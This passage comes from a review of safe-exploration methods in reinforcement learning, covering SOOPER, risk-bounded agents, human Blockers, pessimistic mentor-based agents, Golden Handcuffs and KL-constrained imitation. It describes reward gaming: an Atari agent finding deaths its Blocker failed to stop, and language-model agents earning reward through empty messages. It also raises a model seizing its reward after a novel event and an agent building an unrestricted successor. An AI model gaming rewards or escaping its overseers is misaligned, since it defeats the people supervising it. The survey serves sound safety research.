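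To find better plans, the agent practises inside its learned model, where a crash does no damage. Each imagined run ends when the cautious policy would take over in reality. The agent then receives a low estimate of the reward the cautious policy would have earned from there. It can improve on this only by finding a route that earns more reward than the cautious policy without triggering it. It also gets an exploration bonus for visiting situations where the model is uncertain.

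Wendl and colleagues prove that the average cost of every episode stays within the limit with high probability, and that total regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes. Their assumptions about noise and smoothness resemble ActSafe's. They also assume that the cautious policy is safe in every world the agent considers possible at the start. If the simulator leaves out a real danger, that policy may be unsafe. The guarantee doesn't cover limits on particular states or learning in a single run without restarts. Wendl and colleagues leave both for future work.

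They tested SOOPER on five simulated tasks in which the cautious policy had been trained with the wrong physics, for instance with a pole of a different length. SOOPER stayed within the limit on all five tasks, and each time it earned at least about as much reward as the best of the other methods that stayed within the limit. They then trained it on a real remote-controlled car, which had to reach a goal behind three tyres. How much hitting a tyre counted towards the limit depended on the car's kinetic energy, so a gentle touch counted for less than a crash. In five repetitions, the car stayed within its limit throughout training and ended with roughly twice the reward of the cautious policy.

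### How much optimism and how much pessimism

SOOPER has separate settings for optimism and pessimism, and Wendl and colleagues varied each on the task of swinging up a pole on a cart. The pessimism setting determines how much the agent adds to a predicted cost when its model is uncertain. With higher values, the agent consistently stayed within the cost limit and earned only a little less reward than with lower values.

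The size of the exploration bonus sets the agent's optimism, and a middle value gave the lowest regret. With a small bonus, the agent explored too little to widen the region it treated as safe, so it missed better policies. With a large bonus, it kept exploring when it could have been earning reward. The difference between the settings shrank as the number of episodes grew.

In theory, a badly chosen bonus can lower SOOPER's reward but cannot make it break the limit, because the same check applies to every action the agent proposes. This is an advantage over UCB1 or an optimistic starting value, where more optimism about reward also means more harmful trials. However, if the model's uncertainty estimates are too low, the check lets dangerous actions through.

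The cautious policy also matters. On a navigation task, SOOPER started from three policies with different levels of caution and reached a similar final result with each, always within the limit. In another test, the goal shrank to half its size. An agent that built on a policy trained with the larger goal learned the new task, while agents that learned their main policy from scratch failed to do so within the 200 episodes available. The prior policy therefore both prevented accidents and brought the agent close to the reward.

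### Three priors on a slippery bridge

Mitta, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2023), in *Safeguarded Progress in Reinforcement Learning*, tested how an agent's starting beliefs affect the number of accidents. Their agent has to cross a 20-by-20 grid to a goal beyond a narrow bridge, which takes at least 22 steps. It earns 1 point for reaching the goal and nothing otherwise. An episode ends when the agent reaches the goal, enters an unsafe square or has taken 400 steps.

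In the first version, the agent can move in four directions or stay where it is. It ends up where it intended 96% of the time, and each of the other four outcomes has a 1% chance. It can see which squares within two steps are unsafe, so it never has to enter a square to find out whether it is dangerous, but it does have to learn how likely it is to slip.

One part of the agent, which the paper calls optimistic, learns action values by Q-learning. Its estimates appear to start at zero, so "optimistic" refers to its pursuit of reward rather than to high starting values. The other part estimates the risk of each move, meaning the probability of entering an unsafe square within the next two moves if the agent then moves as safely as it can. It adds a margin for uncertainty, which is three standard deviations when the required confidence is 90% and one standard deviation when it is 50%. The required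 confidence, and therefore the margin, falls as the agent returns to the same square.

The agent then chooses by action value among the moves whose risk is within a set limit. If no move qualifies, it takes the move with the lowest expected risk.

Mitta and colleagues gave the agent one of three priors about its own movement, each made of imagined observations of every move in every square:

- The **uninformed prior** has one observation of each of the five outcomes, so the agent expects to go the right way only 20% of the time.
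- The **vague prior** has 12 observations of the intended outcome and one of each of the others, which gives 75% for the intended outcome and 6.25% for each slip.
- The **accurate prior** has 96 observations of the intended outcome and one of each of the others, which matches the true probabilities.

The second version of the task adds diagonal moves, for a total of nine actions. The table gives averages over ten agents. The remaining episodes ran out of time.

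| Prior | Risk limit | Episodes | Crossings, five actions | Unsafe entries, five actions | Crossings, nine actions | Unsafe entries, nine actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uninformed | 0.33 | 500 | 404.3 | 54.2 | 299.1 | 173.4 |
| Uninformed | 0.01 | 1,500 | 506.0 | 417.9 | 348.9 | 523.2 |
| Vague | 0.33 | 500 | 424.3 | 32.1 | 444.7 | 38.9 |
| Vague | 0.01 | 500 | 384.6 | 0.5 | 17.6 | 14.5 |
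| Accurate | 0.01 | 500 | 407.4 | 14.4 | 391.7 | 15.4 |
| Accurate | 0.0033 | 500 | 421.3 | 1.1 | 430.0 | 2.2 |
| None (Q-learning with a penalty) | None | 1,500 | 414.6 | 990.5 | 367.9 | 1,119.2 |

Ordinary Q-learning entered an unsafe square in about two-thirds of its episodes with five actions, and hardly ever crossed the bridge in the first 500. It learned a near-optimal route in only about half the runs. The cautious agents often learned faster because their episodes lasted long enough for them to reach the bridge. But the comparison favours them, since they could detect nearby unsafe squares, while Q-learning had to discover each one by entering it.

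With five actions and a limit of 0.01, the accurate prior led to 14.4 unsafe entries and the vague one to 0.5. The vague prior was safer because it made the agent overestimate the danger. For example, when an agent with the accurate prior considers moving onto a square beside a single unsafe one, it estimates a 96% chance of arriving there and then a 1% chance of slipping into danger as it moves away. The expected risk is 0.96%, just within the limit. With the vague prior, the estimates are 75% and 6.25%, so the expected risk is 4.7% and the agent rejects the move. Records of where the agents went fit this explanation. Agents with the accurate prior regularly used a square next to an unsafe one, while those with the vague prior passed one square further away.

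The accurate agent obeyed its risk limit, but the limit was too loose, partly because it covers only the next two moves. A 1% risk on each of 22 moves would add up to about a 20% chance of an accident per crossing. When Mitta and colleagues tightened the limit to 0.0033, the accurate agent averaged 1.1 unsafe entries and crossed the bridge more often than the vague one. Over ten agents, that is 11 unsafe entries against five for the vague prior, a difference that could be chance. The accurate prior therefore gave the better result, but only with a limit strict enough that safety didn't depend on the agent overestimating the risk.

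### When caution backfires

Tightening the limit made the uninformed agent more dangerous. With five actions, it entered an unsafe square in 11% of episodes at a limit of 0.33 and in 28% at a limit of 0.01. During its first 500 episodes at the stricter limit, it crossed the bridge fewer than 30 times.

When this agent first comes near an unsafe square, every move looks far too risky and equally bad, so it picks one at random. Suppose it stays put beside a single unsafe square and nothing happens. It now estimates a 17% chance that staying will take it directly into the unsafe square, compared with 20% for each move it hasn't tried. Staying looks safest, so it stays again, which lowers the estimate further. In one run, the agent kept choosing to stay on the same square and left only when it slipped. Pessimism about the other moves had kept it stuck on an action it had barely tested. A greedy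 agent can get stuck in the same way when its starting values for reward are too low.

With nine actions, the agent with the vague prior had a different problem. At a limit of 0.01, it crossed the bridge only 17.6 times in 500 episodes, compared with 384.6 times with five actions. In about 468 episodes, it neither crossed nor had an accident. Mitta and colleagues suggest that the limit was too strict. Diagonal slips probably added to the problem, because they put more squares within one slip of danger.

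Raising the limit to 0.33 increased unsafe entries from 14.5 to 38.9 and crossings from 17.6 to 444.7. The strict agent had about 82 unsafe entries for every 100 crossings, and the lenient one about nine. The strict limit was safer over a fixed number of episodes, but it would cause many more unsafe entries if the robot had to make a certain number of crossings.

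## Learning about danger from others

An agent that can learn about a danger only from its own accidents must cause at least one to learn about it. Someone who already knows about the danger can prevent that accident by blocking the action or by acting in the agent's place when the agent is unsure. The agent then depends on outside help, such as hours of human supervision or a policy that its designers trust.

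### A person who blocks accidents

In *Trial without Error*, a person checked every action an agent chose while it learned an Atari game. If an action would have been catastrophic, the person replaced it with a safe one before it reached the game, and the agent received a penalty. After 4.5 hours, the researchers trained a classifier called the Blocker to imitate the person's decisions. The Blocker then supervised the agent for another 12 to 24 hours.

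Losing an Atari game harms nobody, so the researchers chose certain outcomes to treat as catastrophes. In *Pong*, the agent's paddle must not go near the bottom of the screen, and in *Space Invaders*, the agent must not shoot its own defensive barriers. Agents without oversight broke these rules more than 10,000 times in each game. The supervised agents never broke them and still learned to play well. The *Pong* Blocker also worked for other agents, including one that the researchers had trained to seek out the bottom of the screen.

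The method did less well in *Road Runner*, where the catastrophe was losing a life on the first level. An agent can score more by dying at the right moment, because it then repeats part of the first level, where points are easier to earn. An early version of the Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent found another. It ran along the top of the screen to the corner and waited for the Coyote to kill it. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the training labels and retrained the Blocker. The death rate fell to a fiftieth of the rate without oversight, but the agent still died about 100 times per million frames.

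By searching for reward, the agent was also searching for actions that the Blocker would wrongly allow. An optimistic agent would probably find these actions sooner, because it tries whatever the Blocker allows.

But optimism can also make supervision cheaper, because the Blocker learns from attempted catastrophes. The total time a person needs is

time per decision × decisions per attempted catastrophe × attempted catastrophes needed.

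In *Pong*, the person spent 0.8 seconds on each decision, the agent made 166 decisions per attempt to enter the forbidden zone, and the training data required 120 attempts, which comes to about 4.4 hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid the zone, it made about 100,000 decisions per attempt. Collecting the same data from such a careful agent would have taken 110 days. The researchers suggest using agents that explore aggressively at first, and high starting values are one way to build such an agent. Its attempts do no damage as long as the person blocks every one.

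Some dangers appear only late in training, however reckless the agent is. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, an agent might need 100 million frames to reach every room with a ledge it could fall off, so a person would have to watch for at least a year. The environment must also be slow enough for the person to step in. The experiments included only accidents that changing the agent's action at the last moment can prevent. If the decisive mistake comes hundreds of frames earlier, the person has to understand the game well enough to recognise it.

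*UniIntervene++* (2026) tries to reduce this workload for agents that learn in the real world. A second agent learns when to step in, what to do instead and when to return control. A person can still take over as a last resort, so someone has to remain available.

### A record of bad actions from earlier tasks

Some actions, such as walking into a wall, are bad wherever the agent is going. An agent that has learned several tasks in one environment can find them by comparing its action values and picking out the actions that were much worse than the best alternative in every task. *Learning Transferable Domain Priors for Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Karimpanal, Rana and colleagues, 2019) turns these actions into a record that the agent takes into its next task. When the agent is about to explore with an action rated below average in the record, it rejects the action 95% of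 the time and picks a better-rated one at random.

Compared with ordinary random exploration, the record multiplies the chance of an unsafe exploratory action by

1 − *ρ*(*AC* − *U*) / (*A* − *U*),

where *ρ* is the probability of using the record, *A* the number of actions, *U* the number of unsafe ones, and *C* the share of unsafe actions that the record correctly identifies. With four actions, one of them unsafe, and a *ρ* of 0.95, a perfect record cuts unsafe exploration to 5% of its usual level. A record that identifies 80% of unsafe actions cuts it to 30%, and one that identifies fewer than a quarter makes exploration more dangerous than having no record.

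The agent ignores the record 5% of the time so that it never completely stops trying any action. This makes the method unsuitable when an action could be fatal. The formula also covers only random exploration, so a designer who used optimistic starting values would have to check the agent's greedy choices against the record too.

Karimpanal and colleagues first tested the method on a 21-by-24 grid, using a record from tasks with four different goals. The agent hit fewer obstacles on the way to a fifth goal and learned faster. It also stepped into water less often in an island task and hit fewer hazards in a simulated navigation task. They ran the navigation task only three times. In that task, a method with direct information about the hazards was much safer but earned little reward.

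A record can also become outdated. When Karimpanal and colleagues added or removed some obstacles in the grid, the old record was still a good starting point for learning a new one. When they moved most of the obstacles two squares up and to the right, starting from the old record was slightly worse than starting from nothing.

With this method, the agent doesn't have to repeat its early accidents in every new task. The method does not prevent them in the first place, because the agent learned the earlier tasks by ordinary trial and error. If those tasks took place in a simulator, the accidents would have done no real damage.

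### Assuming the worst about anything new

The Blocker and the record cover only the kinds of danger that someone has already identified or experienced. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, designed an agent that avoids new kinds of disaster without needing a description of them. They started from Sunehag and Hutter's optimistic agent, which plans for the most favourable world on its list, and reversed the idea.

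The agent starts with a prior over possible worlds. At each step, it ranks the worlds by posterior probability and keeps the most likely ones until they cover more than a share *β* of the posterior. It then chooses the policy whose worst-case value across those worlds is highest. Suppose a familiar route is worth 0.7 in either of two worlds, while a shortcut is worth 0.9 in the world with 90% probability and 0 in the other. The shortcut is worth 0.81 on average, so an agent that followed its average belief would take it. With a *β* of 0.8, the pessimistic agent considers only the more likely world and also takes the shortcut. With a *β* of 0.95, it considers both worlds, so it values the shortcut at 0 and takes the familiar route.

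An agent that plans for the worst case would rarely explore, so a mentor explores for it. Before each step, the agent samples a model of the world and a model of the mentor from its posterior, then calculates how much reward the mentor would earn in that world. The agent lets the mentor act if the mentor's reward exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if that worst-case value is zero. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's expected reward eventually at least matches the mentor's and that the probability that the agent defers to the mentor approaches zero.

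The safety theorem covers any event that has not yet happened and that a program can recognise within a set limit on computing resources. For each such event, the agent's list contains a world that behaves exactly like the true one until the event happens and then gives zero reward forever. Experience before the event therefore gives the agent no reason to favour the true world over this one. If *β* is high enough, the agent always includes the disastrous world in its worst case, so it either avoids causing the event or leaves the decision to the mentor.

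Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior used a similar imaginary hell to keep an agent following an arbitrary policy, even a terrible one. In Cohen and Hutter's design, the threat covers anything unprecedented, and the mentor can show that a new action is harmless.

The probability that the agent never causes the event before the mentor does is at least

1 − (1 − *β*) / (*cw*),

where *w* is the prior probability of the true world and *c* is the disastrous world's prior probability divided by *w*. If *w* is 0.001 and *c* is 0.01, a 99% guarantee requires a *β* of 99.99999%. The agent then has to plan for worlds it considers extremely unlikely. Letting the mentor act alone at first would help, because the agent could identify the true world before it takes any action itself. If this raised *w* to 0.5, a *β* of 99.995% would be enough.

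The theorem covers only the first occurrence of the event, so its guarantee no longer applies once the mentor has caused the event, even by accident. The guarantee also applies only to actions that cause the event immediately. A program could in principle recognise actions likely to cause the event later, but it might exceed the set limit.

### Optimistic initialisation in reverse

Optimistic initialisation makes untried actions look better than familiar ones. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, do the opposite. True rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior allows for a reward of −*L*, far worse than any it can actually receive. Familiar actions have turned out better than this, so untried ones look worse by comparison.

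The name refers to an employee who earns too much to risk changing jobs. Suppose the agent's familiar routine gives a reward of 0.8 per step. It considers a new action that leads to the worst reward it thinks possible, −*L*, forever with probability *p*, and otherwise gives the maximum of 1 forever. The new action's expected reward is 1 − (*L* + 1)*p* per step, which beats the routine only if *p* is below 0.2/(*L* + 1). If *L* is 0, the agent accepts any risk below 20%. If *L* is 99, it accepts only risks below 0.2%, because it believes the new action could gain it at most 0.2 per step but lose it almost 100.

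Instead of punishing the agent, the designer can produce the same effect by shifting and shrinking the true rewards while keeping the prior's range the same. An *L* of 99 corresponds to putting all true rewards in the top 1% of the range the agent considers possible.

The agent can't correct its own pessimism about actions it avoids, so mentors have to provide the evidence. In Ebtekar and Cohen's algorithm, a mentor acts in two situations:

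- **When the agent's prospects look bad.** If the predicted value of the agent's best plan is −1 or lower, a mentor takes the next step. With an *L* of 99, this always happens if every available plan has at least a 2% chance of leading immediately to −99 forever.
- **At random.** At step *t*, a mentor takes over with probability 1/*t*^(1/3) and keeps control for ln *t* / (6(1 − *γ*)) steps, where *γ* is the discount factor.

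At all other times, the agent maximises its expected reward. SOOPER also switches to a cautious policy when a separate cost estimate exceeds a limit. The handcuffed agent doesn't need a safety cost, because the imagined loss makes its ordinary value estimates cautious.

Ebtekar and Cohen prove a bound on the agent's regret against its best mentor. Over the first *T* steps, for any positive *ε*, the number of steps at which the agent's expected future reward is lower than the best mentor's by *ε* or more grows more slowly than *T*^(2/3 + *ε*). Ignoring constants and the *ε* in the exponent, the limit is 10,000 steps in the first million, or 1%, and 0.1% of the first billion. Comparing the agent with a mentor avoids the theorem by Cohen, Catt and Hutter that an agent required to match the best possible policy in every computable world must keep risking its own destruction. It also means that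 the agent is guaranteed to do well only if its best mentor does.

The full bound has large constants. With one mentor, an *L* of 99, a discount factor of 0.99 and a prior probability of 1 in 22,000 for the true world, it guarantees nothing until about 10¹⁷ steps. The agent might do well much earlier, but the theorem does not show that it will.

### What the handcuffs prevent

Ebtekar and Cohen measure the complexity of an event by the length, in bits, of the shortest program that can recognise it. If this length is *K* and

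*L* ≥ 2^(*K* + *C*),

where *C* is a fixed constant, the agent never causes the event before a mentor does. The reasoning resembles Cohen and Hutter's. The prior covers all computable worlds and favours those with short descriptions, so it always gives some weight to a world in which the event brings a permanent loss. A simpler event gives that world a shorter description and therefore more weight, so a smaller *L* is enough to keep the agent away from the event.

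Unlike Cohen and Hutter's guarantee, this guarantee holds with certainty and does not weaken when the true world is complicated. It can also still hold after the event first occurs. If *L* is a hundred times the required size, the agent cannot cause the event until mentors have caused it at least nine times.

Each additional bit of complexity doubles the required *L*. A disaster that takes ten more bits to describe requires an *L* about 1,000 times as large, which makes the main terms of the regret bound about a million times as large. The guarantee is therefore most useful against disasters that are simple to describe, even if nobody has described them, and it may not cover a harm that depends on many particular details.

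No computer can run the agent exactly, because its prior includes every computable world. Limiting the prior to a smaller set of worlds, as Cohen and Hutter do, makes the calculation possible but still far too slow. Ebtekar and Cohen hope that neural networks could approximate the agent, but note that experiments will have to show whether it can be both safe and useful.

The agent also cannot tell a good new event from a bad one. If a task requires something that none of its mentors can do, the caution that prevents disasters may also keep the agent from completing it. Another unsolved problem is that the agent might build a successor without its restrictions, which a mentor might be unable to stop.

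### Why an imitation is not enough

A simpler approach is to let the agent seek reward but penalise it for departing from a policy that people trust. Developers of language models use a version of this when they train a model to predict human text, then train it further on rewards while limiting how far it moves from the original model. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) explain in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* why this can fail when the original model is only an imitation of the trusted policy.

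The limit applies to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here measures how strongly the agent's actions would indicate that the agent, rather than the original model, chose them. Suppose a trusted driver never runs a red light, but the imitation, trained on limited data, assigns a 1% probability to running one. By the usual measure of prediction, the imitation is excellent, with an error of only 0.01. An agent that copies the imitation exactly receives no penalty, yet it runs one red light in 100. If the limit applied to divergence from the driver's real policy, running even one red light in 100 would carry an infinite penalty.

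More training data doesn't fully solve the problem. A Bayesian imitation that considers every computable policy includes one that behaves like the driver until the first snowfall and then does whatever earns the most reward. Drives before the first snowfall provide no evidence against that policy. When the snow comes, the agent can switch to maximising reward and incur a one-time penalty. Cohen and colleagues prove that this penalty depends on the complexity of the reward and the new event, and not directly on the amount of data. With more data, fewer simple events remain unseen, but the complexity of the simplest unseen event grows extremely slowly.

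Cohen and Hutter's agent is cautious because it keeps open the hypothesis that the new event will be disastrous, which no past experience can refute. The imitating agent also keeps a hypothesis that past experience can't refute, but this one allows it to do something the trusted person would never do, because it supposes that the person would now act differently.

Cohen and colleagues tested part of this argument with Mixtral, a language model. An agent based on the model played a teacher in a written conversation and earned more reward when the student's replies were more positive. The agent could diverge from the original model by a total of at most 10 or 20 nats per conversation. A limit of 10 nats lets the agent always follow a pattern of behavior that the original model would follow with a probability of about 1 in 22,000.

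The agents learned to send empty messages. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned a reward of 0.5, so the agents could reliably earn reward when both sides stayed silent. The first few silences used much of the agents' budget, but continuing the pattern used very little more. Another language model compared transcripts and chose the original model's teacher over the trained one in 85% of cases with the smaller budget and 89% with the larger one. In longer conversations with the same total budget, the share of empty messages stayed about the same or rose.

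The result is bad but not dangerous, and it comes from only six trained agents. The researchers discarded a seventh that had not learned to earn much reward. The result shows that an agent can exploit simple behavior that an imitation fails to rule out. The researchers are most concerned that a language model could wait for a new event and then seize control of its reward, but the result doesn't show this happening.

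The proposed solution is pessimistic imitation. The agent takes each action with the lowest probability that any plausible model of the trusted person assigns to it, and asks for help the rest of the time. For example, if three models assign probabilities of 60%, 50% and 70% to turning left, and the remainder to turning right, the agent turns left 50% of the time, turns right 30% of the time, and asks for help the remaining 20%. If the correct model is among the plausible ones, the agent never takes an action that the person would never take.

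Nobody knows how to compute this imitation efficiently. A group of neural networks could stand in for the plausible models, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the group covers every relevant possibility. In a related method, *Learning to be cautious* (2025) trains a group of networks to predict rewards, and the agent looks for a policy that does well even under the less favourable predictions. This method needs no task-specific safety information, so the designer doesn't have to list dangers. But the agent has reason to be cautious only where the networks disagree, so it gets no warning of a danger they all miss.

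### How often the agent defers

Rohin Shah, commenting on a forum post about Cohen and Hutter's paper, objected that a sufficiently cautious agent might leave everything to its mentor. Cohen, posting as michaelcohen (2020), had written that he did not know how useful the agent would be if it were pessimistic enough to trust. He also expected a more pessimistic agent to need more observations before it started acting and to be less likely to outperform a human.

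The objection is wrong if taken literally, because for any *β* below 1, the chance of deferring approaches zero and the agent eventually makes nearly all decisions itself. It also doesn't have to copy the mentor. In an example from Cohen and Hutter, the mentor flips a coin to choose between two actions, one with a reward of 1 and the other with a reward of 0.5. At any level of pessimism, the agent learns to choose the better action more than half the time.

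But the proof gives no deadline for the agent to stop deferring to its mentor. An agent that left almost everything to its mentor for a hundred years would satisfy the theorem, so the objection is still serious for any agent with a limited working life.

Ebtekar and Cohen's schedule gives an estimate of how many random turns the mentors take. The table shows this estimate for a discount factor of 0.99 and excludes the mentors' other turns.

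| Step | Chance that a turn begins | Length of turn, in steps | Share of steps taken by mentors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% | 115 | 93% |
| 1 million | 1% | 230 | 70% |
| 1 billion | 0.1% | 345 | 26% |
| 1 trillion | 0.01% | 461 | 4% |

After a million steps, mentors still make most of the decisions. With a discount factor of 0.9, the agent gives less weight to the distant future, so the turns are shorter and the mentors' share at that point is about 19%. A designer could also choose fewer turns but would lose this guarantee.

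The agent's caution adds less to the mentors' workload than its need to explore does. With an *L* of 99 and a prior probability of 1 in 22,000 for the true world, the agent defers to a mentor because of low predicted values at most 99,000 times on average over its whole life. This limit grows in proportion to *L*, so protection against more complicated disasters could require many millions of deferrals.

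The pessimistic imitation has a weaker limit on how often it asks for help. The cubes of its probabilities of asking add up to a finite total, so the probability must approach zero, but it can still ask many times. For example, a probability of 1/*t*^0.4 at step *t* meets this condition and leads to about 6,600 requests on average in the first million steps.

A person could answer 6,600 requests but could hardly control a robot for most of a million steps. A conventional control program could do so, and the theory allows any safe policy to serve as a mentor. The mentor must act safely whenever it has control, but unlike the person in *Trial without Error*, it doesn't have to recognise every dangerous action the agent might propose. Acting safely is demanding because the agent is most likely to hand over control in unfamiliar situations, where a program that is safe under ordinary conditions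 may fail.
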